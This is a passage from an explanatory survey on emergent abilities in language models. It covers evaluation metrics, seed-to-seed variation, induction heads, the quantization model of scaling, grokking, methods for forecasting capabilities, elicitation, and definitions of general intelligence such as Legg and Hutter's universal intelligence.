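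The wording of the new definition, like that of the old one, doesn't mention suddenness. The formula adds the flat stretch but allows f to rise gently after it. In these experiments, the curve bends at 2.2 and then climbs gradually, although the climb still can't be extrapolated from the flat stretch before it.

For MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with the probability of the right option, and the curve still bent. The Brier score gave a more ambiguous result, because it was already improving before the loss reached 2.2. It adds up the squared gaps between the model's probability for each of the four options and the target, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Du and colleagues argue that the early improvement isn't progress on the task. A model that is always certain of option A averages 1.5, and a model that gives every option 25% gets 0.75, but both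 ignore the question. Only a score below 0.75 shows knowledge, and the models got there only at the 2.2 threshold. Du and colleagues suspect that the same problem affects the smooth Brier curves that Schaeffer and colleagues drew for LaMDA, where, by Du and colleagues' reckoning, only the largest model beat a uniform guess.

The argument is right about the ability to answer exam questions. Early improvement in a continuous score does not clearly signal the later improvement, because a model could reach 0.75 and stay there. A sceptic can still reply that a model has learned something when it stops making confident wrong guesses, and that the continuous score detected this early.

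The evidence for the threshold is also weaker than "more than 30 models" suggests. The 28 smaller models, trained on at most 500 billion tokens, stayed close to guessing on all four datasets, so only the three longer training runs show the bend. The continuous scores cover only the two exams. The value 2.2 applies only to this corpus and tokeniser. It is also unclear why these four datasets behave differently. Learning the multiple-choice format could explain a sudden rise on MMLU, but RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start. Du and colleagues think the difference is due to difficulty.

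### Hundreds of runs of the same recipe

Scaling studies usually train one model at each size, so they can't separate the effect of size from random variation between runs. A group at Harvard measured that variation in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 random seeds at every size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. The smallest models all failed the longer sums. At many larger sizes, the runs split into a high-accuracy cluster and a low-accuracy cluster.

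Exact-match scoring could have caused the split, so the group also scored each sum by the highest loss on any of its tokens. The two clusters remained under this score, which changes smoothly as long as the loss on each token does.

Two clusters can make single runs jump while the underlying odds change smoothly. Suppose that a failed run scores 5% and a successful run 90%, and that the chance of success rises by 20 points with each step in size:

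| Model size | Chance that a run succeeds | Average score over many runs | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 10% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 2 | 30% | 30.5% | 5% |
| 3 | 50% | 47.5% | 5% or 90% |
| 4 | 70% | 64.5% | 90% |
| 5 (largest) | 90% | 81.5% | 90% |

The average score rises by 17 points with each step up in model size. A laboratory that trains one model per size does not see this average, because each of its models scores either 5% or 90%. In 57% of cases it finds a single clean jump, which may fall between any two neighbouring sizes. In 41% of cases some larger model scores 5% after a smaller one has scored 90%. A continuous score would still show these jumps and drops, because the two kinds of run differ under that score too.

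The addition experiment followed this pattern. The most common accuracy jumped at a certain size, while the share of runs above 20% accuracy and the average accuracy of those runs mostly rose gradually. However, highly successful runs appeared abruptly, forming a separate cluster as soon as the models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. This was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, and the group takes it to be the minimum capacity for the task.

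To study a larger language model without training it from scratch dozens of times, the group used the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model. They reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, then trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU practice questions, repeating this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most models scored near zero because they did not give a valid option. With 10%, the models split into one cluster near zero and another at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. With more than 20%, all 80 models scored about 25% or better. The split at 10% remained when the researchers measured loss on the answers, and a statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution (p < 0.001). The distribution of training loss, by contrast, had one smooth peak.

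This ability is rather limited, since the upper cluster differs from the lower one mainly in answering with a valid option. Resetting two layers also reproduces only part of the randomness of a full training run.

In a grammar experiment, small transformers learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both "move the first auxiliary verb" and "move the main auxiliary verb". The two rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Moving the main auxiliary gives the correct question, "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while moving the first gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Of 80 six-layer models trained on the same mixture, most scored 100% on such sentences and some scored 0%. Three-layer models clustered around 70% and seemed to apply neither rule consistently.

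These results partly support both sides. Wei and colleagues were right that two models can differ in kind, and changing the score does not remove the difference. But the size at which a jump appears depends partly on the random seed, so a smaller model might have succeeded with a different one. Schaeffer and colleagues were right to look for an underlying quantity that changes smoothly. In the addition experiment, that quantity was the probability that a run succeeds, which a better score for a single run cannot reveal.

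### Learning where to look

The clusters don't explain what a successful run has learned that a failed one has not, but for a few simple abilities the difference is in the attention heads. Each layer of a transformer has several heads, and for every token in the text, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it. The weights add up to 1, and the head passes on information from each token in proportion to its weight. The table of these weights for a text is the head's attention pattern. Early in training the patterns are often close to uniform, so a head draws about equally on all the tokens it weights.

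*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the best-known case, which Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022. After the text "A B C A B", a model can predict C using two attention heads in different layers. The first attaches to each token a record of the token before it. The second, called an induction head, searches for an earlier token whose record matches the current token. The current token is B, so the induction head finds C and raises the probability that C comes next.

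Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model gains from earlier text by subtracting its loss on the 50th token from its loss on the 500th. This continuous measure changed abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, just as induction heads formed, while the overall loss showed only a small bump. They also altered the architecture to give each position information about the previous token. One-layer models then acquired the ability, which they otherwise never do, and deeper models acquired it earlier. This is stronger evidence that induction heads produce the ability than the timing alone, because changing how the heads form affected whether and when the ability appeared.

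*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports an equally steep rise in five sets of Pythia models, a family of open models with published checkpoints, or copies saved throughout training. On repeated random sequences, having seen the sequence before lowered the loss by 0.022 at 1.07 billion training tokens and by 9.7 at about 2.1 billion. These are neighbouring checkpoints, so the rise may have taken anything up to a billion tokens.

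*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies random seeds and attention heads together, using Pythia models of 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. The models had to repeat a string of digits, complete a word that had appeared earlier, continue a numbered list, and choose between two people named in a sentence. The researchers counted an ability as present when the model ranked the right token first, and searched for the first checkpoint where this happened.

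On the digit task, all the models with 160 or 410 million parameters eventually succeeded, but some smaller ones never did. Larger models succeeded earlier on average, though the timing varied among models of the same size. Whether the right token is the model's first choice is a pass-or-fail criterion, so the researchers also plotted that token's probability. It stayed very small and then jumped between two consecutive checkpoints.

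They tested the role of attention by transplanting patterns between checkpoints:

1. They gave the prompt to the first checkpoint with the ability and recorded the attention pattern of every head.
2. They gave the same prompt to the preceding checkpoint, which lacked the ability, and overwrote the pattern of one head with the recorded one. The parameters stayed as they were.
3. They ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the right token.
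4. They overwrote the patterns of the top 16 heads together.

The last step recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints, but no single head was enough. On the digit task, the important heads included one that attended to the previous token and one that attended to the earlier copy. The older checkpoint could apparently already do the rest of the task once the transplanted patterns directed its attention to the right tokens.

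The transplant advances the ability by only one checkpoint, and the recorded patterns also reflect whatever the later model's lower layers had learned. The researchers chose the 16 heads using the same prompt on which they measured the effect. Across different copying prompts in the 410-million-parameter models, the top heads overlapped by about 23% on average, compared with 5% for heads picked at random. The top heads therefore depend only partly on the prompt.

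### Tasks with a known pattern

Ordinary language has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues built two artificial tasks that each have one. In the first, the model sees 16 random bits and must produce 16 more. Each new bit depends on three particular earlier bits, which the model has to discover, and is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The loss stayed level for long periods and fell in steps. In the step they examined closely, two attention heads went from spreading their attention to concentrating on the three bits that determined one output.

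The second task uses one-dimensional relatives of the Game of Life. Each cell in a row has one of four colours, and its next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. The model must work out from the preceding rows which of 256 rule tables applies. The pattern of cells it needs to look at is simple, but harder to find in longer rows. With short rows the loss fell smoothly, with longer ones it fell abruptly after a plateau, and with 512 cells no model made progress in 10,000 training steps.

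The researchers then nudged every head towards the correct pattern. Models learned the first task smoothly and almost at once, and the plateau in the second task shrank to about 100 steps, whatever the length of the row. Adding heads also helped in both tasks, but only up to a point in the second, because each head there needs a minimum capacity. The researchers suggest that each head searches for the pattern separately, so more heads give more chances of finding it. That would explain why larger models usually acquire an ability sooner and why luck matters less for them, although the experiments don't show that the same thing happens in language models.

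### Small jumps under a smooth loss curve

If abilities arrive suddenly, it seems odd that the loss falls so smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed an explanation. They suppose that a network's knowledge consists of separate units, or quanta, each of which it has either learned or not. A quantum might be a fact, or a skill such as continuing a numbered list. Networks learn the most frequently useful ones first, and the frequencies follow a power law: the share of predictions that need quantum number k is

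p_k ∝ k^−(α+1).

Suppose that each prediction needs one quantum, and that learning it cuts the loss on those predictions from b to a. After the first n quanta, the average loss is approximately

L_n ≈ a + c·n^−α,

where c is a constant. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size, and the loss follows the familiar scaling law.

If α = 1, about 5.8% of the removable loss remains after 10 quanta, 3.0% after 20, and 1.5% after 40, so doubling the number of quanta roughly halves the remaining loss. Quantum number 101 matters for about one prediction in 17,000. If a model goes from useless to perfect at those predictions, the average loss falls by about 1/17,000 of the removable total, which is too little to see on a graph.

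Michaud and colleagues built a dataset of 500 subtasks, some much more frequent than others. In each subtask, the model had to determine whether the sum of three particular bits out of 100 was odd or even. The loss on each subtask stayed level and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks, while the average loss fell smoothly along a power law.

Real text fits the model less neatly. The researchers tracked the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models of increasing size. On a few tokens the loss dropped at one particular size, but on most it fell at several. They borrow terms from genetics and call the first kind monogenic, meaning it depends on one quantum, and the second polygenic, meaning it depends on several. On this account, a benchmark will jump if it depends on one quantum, or on several that are close together in the frequency order.

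That explanation reconciles the theory with gradual curves, but it also makes the theory hard to refute, since any gradual curve can count as polygenic. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and they concede that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. They had only one training run per model size, so some of the abrupt drops in loss on individual tokens could be noise. Baherwani and colleagues later found that the ability to handle numbered lists, one of the skills Michaud's group had identified, does appear abruptly in Pythia models.

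*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quantization model predicts the effect of parameters well but usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with training steps. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) adds that a jump on a task doesn't show whether a network learned one reusable skill or several at once. The theory's most important point for emergence doesn't depend on these details. Many abrupt changes can average out to a smooth curve, so a smooth loss curve is no evidence that abilities arrive gradually.

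### Slow changes behind sudden scores

An abrupt change in behaviour can also have a gradual cause. The standard example is grokking, which Power and colleagues reported in 2022. They trained small networks on modular arithmetic, which works like a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. The networks soon got every training problem right but stayed near chance on new ones. After much more training on the same problems, their score on new problems rose sharply.

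In 2023 Nanda and colleagues found that such a network ends up adding numbers with trigonometric identities, and they traced the components of this method back through earlier checkpoints. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the method had been developing steadily while the score was flat, alongside memorised answers. The score rose once the general method was complete, and training then removed the memorised answers. Similarly, in controlled experiments on induction, many heads developed the behaviour gradually, and their combined effect produced the sharp change.

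Du and colleagues compare their threshold at 2.2 to grokking, but grokking experiments repeat a small set of problems many times, while 93% of the documents in Du's corpus appeared only once. The survey finds no evidence that the numerical results of grokking experiments apply to large language model training.

Some changes in larger models are sudden and reversible. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested checkpoints of the open model OLMo3 on prompts that offer a tempting shortcut. One prompt lists sums whose answers happen to be 1, 2, 3 and so on, then asks for the answer to a sum that breaks the sequence. The 32-billion-parameter model got 81% of these right after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. The swings also appeared in a continuous score, the probability of the right answer minus the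 probability of the shortcut answer. Results on ten ordinary datasets stayed stable throughout training.

A single further training step barely changed the model's answers, even with a large step size. The collapse must therefore have built up over many steps, and it looks instantaneous only because the checkpoints are 20 billion tokens apart. Wen and colleagues conjecture that general methods and shortcuts compete for limited capacity, and that the most recent training data determines which prevails.

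Models can lose abilities during training, so whether an ability seems to appear at a given scale may depend on which checkpoint the researchers tested. Baherwani and colleagues assumed that an ability stays once it appears, and they checked that this held for their tasks. It doesn't always hold, even for Pythia. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* reports that a 70-million-parameter model partly lost its induction heads later in training, with their score falling from 0.93 to 0.36.

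### From small models to frontier models

Only Du's and Wen's groups used models with 32 billion parameters, the largest in these experiments. The direct evidence on attention patterns comes from models with less than half a billion parameters and from skills such as copying digits. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether these results extend to more sophisticated abilities.

At 160 million parameters, luck no longer determined the final outcome for copying, so it is unlikely to matter for such skills in a frontier model. It may still matter for skills at the limit of what a large model can learn. Wen and colleagues found that the 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 used the general method more often than the 7-billion-parameter version but showed the same instability on harder tasks. Evidence from repeated full training runs is more reassuring. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a 2025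 study in which van der Wal and colleagues found that abilities generally appeared at similar stages across seeds, although a few runs differed substantially.

The Harvard group used toy models and partly reset ones because training many seeds at large scale costs too much. That cost also makes a jump between two generations of a frontier model hard to interpret, because with one run of each, nobody can tell whether the larger model crossed a capacity threshold or the smaller one had an unlucky seed. Frontier models also acquire skills after this first stage of training, for instance through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. None of these experiments followed an ability through that later stage.

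## Whether a new ability can be predicted before it appears

How sharply a score rises with model size doesn't determine whether the rise can be forecast, but early work on emergence treated sharpness and unpredictability as one property. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described the forecasting problem in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), four months before Wei and colleagues published their list of emergent abilities. They observed that a developer can forecast a larger model's loss well enough to justify the cost of building it, but can't predict which particular tasks the model will be able to do. They compared this to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than a single day.

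Ganguli and colleagues gave three-digit addition, exam questions and programming as examples. Every version of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30% on the exam questions in MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60%. The share of working programs written by a family of Google models rose very little over a hundredfold increase in size, then went from 6% at 68 billion parameters to 13% at 138 billion. They wrote that such abilities can emerge "quite unpredictably and abruptly". These results are evidence that the abilities emerged abruptly, but to show that they were also unpredictable, someone would have to make a forecast from the smaller models and see it fail.

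### Sharp but predictable, smooth but unpredictable

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) tested dozens of public models on four tasks from the list that Wei and colleagues compiled: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Earlier studies had used about five models. With more models, the scores on each task followed an S-shaped curve that was flat, then steep, then flat again. A curve fitted only to the weaker models often predicted where the scores of stronger models would start to rise steeply, even when the weaker models scored barely above chance.

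The opposite case comes from the odd-pattern tasks on which Hu and colleagues found accelerating progress. In one, the model had to pick up an unusual date format from examples in the prompt. Success improved smoothly with model size, starting from the smallest model at 30 million parameters, but the standard scaling formula, fitted to small models, would have underestimated how well larger models did.

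Hu's group suggest that a network may contain several mechanisms for the same task, each with its own scaling law, and that the best one determines the result. If mechanism *i* succeeds with probability exp(−cᵢN^−αᵢ), where N is the number of parameters, a mechanism that starts out worse can overtake one that improves more slowly. Here is an invented example:

| Model size (smallest = 1) | Mechanism A: exp(−10N^−0.2) | Mechanism B: exp(−100N^−0.8) | Better of the two |
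|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% | practically 0 | 0.005% |
| 10 | 0.18% | 0.00001% | 0.18% |
| 100 | 1.9% | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| 1,000 | 8.1% | 67% | 67% |

Fitting the formula to the two smallest models would give a forecast of 8% for the largest, because mechanism B had no measurable effect at those sizes. A curve with two mechanisms fitted the real data better than the standard formula. This is weak support for the idea, since a curve with more adjustable parameters usually fits better, and Hu's group call their own test superficial.

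### Why multiple-choice scores lose track of scale

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that better scores would make progress predictable. The following year they returned to the question with a larger group. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed the calculation of a multiple-choice score step by step:

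1. The model assigns a log-likelihood to the right answer. This is the logarithm of its probability when it competes with everything else the model could write.
2. Undoing the logarithm gives the probability itself.
3. Dividing that by the total probability of the listed options gives the right answer's share among them.
4. Accuracy is 1 if the right answer has the largest share, and 0 otherwise. The Brier score also starts from these shares.

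The researchers used five model families and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between training compute and the score at each step across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first step. Undoing the logarithm left the rank correlations unchanged because it preserves the order of the models' scores. Restricting the comparison to the listed options cut the proportion of questions above 0.75 to about 40%. Converting the shares to a Brier score made little difference, but converting them to accuracy weakened the correlations further.

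An invented question with two options shows how the third step does the damage:

| Model | Probability of the right option | Probability of the wrong option | Right option's share | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1% | 0.5% | 67% | 1 |
| Medium | 2% | 3% | 40% | 0 |
| Large | 4% | 2% | 67% | 1 |

The probability of the right option doubles each time, which is regular enough to forecast. The share and the accuracy fall and then rise again because the probability of the wrong option changes differently. A model that learns more science presumably also learns which wrong answers sound plausible, so the probability it gives them can rise too. Forecasting accuracy therefore requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong options as well. The group found some regularity in how these change with compute and think that scaling laws for them may be possible.

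The Brier score result is evidence that a continuous score alone does not restore predictability. However, correlation on single questions is a severe test, because much of the noise may cancel out over a thousand questions. The group cites work by Gadre and others that found clearer trends by pooling dozens of benchmarks. The explanation also applies only to multiple-choice tests, and the group's largest model had 13 billion parameters.

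### Fine-tuning small models to bring the jump forward

A new ability is hardest to predict when every existing model is still guessing at the task. OpenAI forecast some of GPT-4's scores from models trained with a thousandth of its compute, but on tasks where small models already had some success. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, looked for early signs of an ability in models that were still guessing. They fine-tuned the models, training them further on examples of the task. After fine-tuning, weaker models began to do better than guessing, and with more examples, even weaker models did so.

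They described each curve with a flat stretch and a slope:

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B,

where L is the loss from pre-training (the initial training on general text), B is the score from guessing, A is the steepness and E is the loss at which the score takes off. Like Du and colleagues, they measured scale by loss instead of model size. The take-off point depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

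E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C.

The researchers fine-tune many saved copies of one small model on random samples of the data, some with only a few hundred examples. They fit all the curve's constants to the results at once, then extend the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. This gives an estimate, with a range of uncertainty, of the loss at which the ability should appear in a model without fine-tuning.

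To test this, they used copies of the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA, an open model, and checked the forecasts against versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tasks, the forecast was within 0.1 of the true loss. They then withheld the better copies to see how early a forecast would still work. It worked with about 4.3 times less compute than the first successful model on MMLU, 3.9 times less on the maths problems of GSM8K, 2.3 times less on judging whether sentences are grammatical, and 1.9 times less on common-sense questions. Earlier forecasts failed, some badly, and on GSM8K one failed between two that succeeded.

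A forecast for a harder task shows how large an error in model size that margin of 0.1 can allow. Meta's Llama 2 models almost never solved the programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, and even the largest, with 70 billion parameters, succeeded only 0.16% of the time. Snell and colleagues forecast that success would begin at a loss 0.15 lower than that model's, which they converted to about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. By the same conversion, an error of 0.1 would correspond to roughly a tripling in size. Nobody could check the forecast, because Llama 2 has no model larger than 70 billion parameters.

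The method was more immediately useful for comparing training data. It correctly forecast that OpenLLaMA's second version, which differed only in its training text, would start improving on MMLU before the first. But the method gives little warning, because it can predict an ability only two to four times ahead in compute. The group also warns that fine-tuning may work less well for agents, which must combine many skills.

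### Forecasting from public models

Ruan and colleagues avoided training anything. They collected the scores of 77 public models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and a programming test called HumanEval. They then used principal component analysis, a technique that looks for the combinations of scores along which models differ most. One combination, roughly an average of all the benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and three accounted for about 97%. Calling these three numbers S₁, S₂ and S₃, the forecast for a new task is

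accuracy ≈ σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x).

The function σ gives the curve its S-shape, and the researchers fit the other constants to weak models. They usually fit them to the 47 models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, then tested the forecasts on the 30 models trained with more. Forecasts from training compute alone were much worse, because some model families gain more capability from the same compute than others.

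"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" published its fitted curves in May 2024 and compared them with results from 20 newer models that September, the largest of which had 405 billion parameters. The forecasts for the four "emergent" tasks held up, which is better evidence than a curve fitted after the results are known. The method also predicted GPT-4's results on two collections of agent tasks from weaker models' ordinary benchmark scores, but this test was very small, with two held-out models on one collection and only GPT-4 on the other.

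The main limitation is that the formula needs benchmark scores, which a model has only after someone has trained it. The method is therefore mostly useful for predicting what else a model with known scores can do. Forecasting a model that doesn't exist yet also requires assuming that its S values will follow the trend of its family. In the families tested, these values rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, but a change in the training method could break that trend. Leaked test questions could also distort the benchmark scores, and the study did not cover fine-tuning or lengthy reasoning when a model answers.

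### Counting very rare successes

Hu and colleagues also used PassUntil, their method of repeated attempts, to predict the success rate of a 2.4-billion-parameter model before its training began. They based the prediction on the success rates of models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They fitted a separate curve to each question, because an easy question can reach 100% while a hard one is still near zero. For questions the small models never solved, they estimated the success rate from the loss on the right answer.

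| Task | Forecast | Actual | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code, first series of models | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% too low |
| Writing code, second series | 4.402% | 4.279% | 2.9% too high |
| Questions about dates | 0.352% | 0.346% | 1.7% too high |
| Naming films from emoji | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% too high |

The 0.05% error given in the paper's abstract is the best of the four. With one curve per test instead of one per question, the errors ranged from about 9% to 21%. The extrapolation was also modest, since the largest model was 1.6 times the size of the next largest. It used about 2.6 times as much compute because the training text grew in proportion to model size.

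The method needs an automatic way to check each attempt. On three of the eight odd-pattern tasks, at least one of the smallest models never succeeded, even in 100,000 attempts. In those cases a tester can make the task easier, as van Adrichem and colleagues did in 2026 with partly masked solutions to maths problems. Berti and colleagues describe another approach, by Zhang and others, which uses simpler tasks whose scores correlate with later success on the hard one.

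All these forecasts concern models trained in a fairly uniform way. When the random seed determines whether a training run succeeds, as in the Harvard group's addition experiment, even a perfect forecasting method could give only the probability that the next model will succeed.

### Abilities that appear after training

A model's apparent abilities also depend on elicitation, which means drawing out what a trained model can already do, for instance by rewording the prompt, adding solved examples, allowing more attempts or providing tools. Ganguli and colleagues argued that whole areas of competence may stay unknown until someone happens to supply the right input. Their example was AI Dungeon, a fantasy game whose makers had fine-tuned GPT-3 for role-play. Players found that they could get the game to discuss any topic with suitable inputs.

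Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning, is the best-known case. It can raise scores on maths problems considerably without changing the model's parameters. This kind of gain may be predictable. Ruan and colleagues used only weak models to fit one curve for GSM8K with chain-of-thought prompts and one without, and both curves predicted the scores of stronger models well. The benefit of chain-of-thought prompting grew with the model's general ability, and it grew more than the added benefit of having the model answer five times and taking the most common answer.

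Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before they answer. This can raise a score without changing model size or pre-training loss, so a forecast based only on those quantities will miss the gain. It is often hard to tell whether such training creates an ability or makes an existing one reliable. When Hu and colleagues gave four small models 10,000 attempts at questions they normally failed, the models got most of the questions right at least once. If further training made those rare successes common, the score would jump even though the models could already produce the answers. Snell and colleagues similarly don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the network or brings out something already there.

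In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models Just In-Context Learning?* (2023), Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues concluded after more than 1,000 experiments that most supposedly emergent abilities come from in-context learning, combined with memory and knowledge of language. In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt. Tests of emergent abilities usually supply such examples or use models trained to follow instructions, and Lu's group argued that instruction training lets a model apply the same mechanism to a description of the task. They found no evidence of reasoning as a separate emergent ability.

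If this argument is right, one general ability, in-context learning, explains many surprising ones as it comes to work on more tasks. That would simplify the explanation, but it wouldn't make forecasting much easier. In-context learning also improves with scale, and Hu's group saw accelerating progress on the odd-pattern tasks, which were designed to measure it. The argument also matters less to anyone concerned with what people can do with a model, because users can put examples in their prompts. The experiments used models that predate long reasoning training, so they don't establish what current models do.

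Success on a test is stronger evidence that a model has an ability than failure is that it lacks one. If a model solves new problems that it could not have guessed or memorised, it has the ability. If it fails, the tester knows only that it failed with that prompt, those tools and that number of attempts. The failure becomes stronger evidence as the tester rules out other explanations, for example by fine-tuning the model on the task and trying thousands of times, but it never proves that the ability is absent, because another method of elicitation may work. A claim that a model "cannot" do something should therefore include how hard the testers tried to elicit it.

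### "Sudden" and "gradual" without a scale of capability

The discussion so far concerns scores on particular tests, but people also say that AI capability in general is advancing steadily or leaping ahead. Lewis (2026), in *General capability – and capabilities generally – have no good y-axis*, argues that such statements have no firm meaning. Comparing the sizes of two steps requires an interval scale, on which one more unit always means the same amount. Temperature in degrees Celsius is measured on an interval scale, but exam marks are not. A pupil with 6 out of 10 is probably better at maths than one with 4, but we wouldn't conclude that the first pupil is 50% better.

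Equal steps in a score can differ greatly in importance, depending on the task. Nearly all of an autopilot's value depends on the last fraction of a percent, while a system that made scientific breakthroughs even occasionally would be transformative. Lewis sees no way to decide how the axis should be scaled without a theory of what capability is, and the choice of scale can determine whether a curve bends upwards or is straight.

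Lewis's most striking example uses time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. The increase in minutes was larger than all the progress from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5, but it was only about 1.3 doublings, compared with 8.2 doublings from one minute to 293. Both time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, also show an apparent acceleration in 2024. Lewis suspects that this partly reflects new tests that separate reasoning models more finely, though he calls the evidence far from conclusive.

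His argument undermines claims about the size and acceleration of progress, but flat stretches and declines remain on any rescaled axis that keeps the scores in the same order. OLMo3's drop from 81% to 0% and back was therefore a real reversal on that task. A flat stretch, however, can result from a test that is too hard.

The best reply is that many useful questions don't need a scale of capability. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an earlier post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar complaint to Lewis's but exempts measures with natural units, among which it includes an agent's profits, the time people save by using AI, and time horizons. Lewis would answer that hours are real units of time but not units of capability, just as a person who reacts twice as fast is not twice as clever. The post also argues that whether a model can yet do a particular thing has an answer whichever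 axis is used, which is harder to dispute. A reader who commented on Lewis's post added that even temperature scales rest partly on convention, and that engineers manage by choosing a concrete outcome and testing which measurements predict it. Lewis also recommends arguing about specifics where possible.

Forecasts of particular abilities are specific enough to be proved wrong, however the results are plotted. Snell's group forecast the loss at which a model would begin to do better than guessing on MMLU, and Hu's group forecast how often a larger model would write working code.

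## What it means for a system to be general

A system can be extremely good at one thing without being general. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, contrasts pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general. Performance and breadth are separate qualities, and even a sharp jump on one benchmark is evidence only about performance. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that roughly matches humans in both, but researchers have not agreed on how to measure breadth. They have proposed measuring success across all possible tasks, efficiency at learning new ones, rank among skilled people, and results on a battery of tests of mental abilities. These measures can rank the same two systems in opposite orders.

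### Success in every possible environment

The most abstract proposal comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, who wanted a definition that would fit any agent, whether a person or a program. In words, intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In symbols:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), where the sum runs over every environment μ in the set E.

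- π is the agent, meaning any rule that takes everything observed so far and returns the next action.
- μ is an environment, a computable rule that takes the history so far and returns an observation and a reward. It might be a coin-guessing game or chess.
- E is the set of all such environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
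- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights give simple environments most of the influence. If one environment takes ten bits more to describe than another, it counts about a thousandth as much. Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the data is preferable. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial also fits and gives 58. Weighting environments by simplicity rewards agents that prefer simple explanations in this way. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments but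 rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. That appeal is open to doubt, because the problems a system will face may not be simple.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess, which is a single environment with a small weight. A much cruder program that keeps a table of which action has worked best after each observation, and picks that action nine times in ten, scores higher. It would play chess terribly, but it earns some reward in almost every environment.

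Nobody can compute Υ exactly, because nobody can compute K. Finding a program that describes an environment shows only that K is no larger than the length of that program. Showing that no shorter program describes it would require running all the shorter ones, and some of them never stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which programs will stop. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", which makes it hard to turn into a practical test.

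K also depends on the choice of programming language. Legg and Hutter point out that switching languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator, which they expect to be small. But K is an exponent in the formula, so a 20-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Two reasonable languages could therefore rank the same pair of agents differently.

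The definition also doesn't account for how much computation an agent needs. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and every possible future, gets the highest score, but no computer could run it.

### Efficiency at learning new skills

François Chollet objected in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task may reflect preparation instead of intelligence, because a developer with enough training data can make a system skilled at almost any task. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given the knowledge it started with and the experience it has had. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, accordingly defines AGI in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

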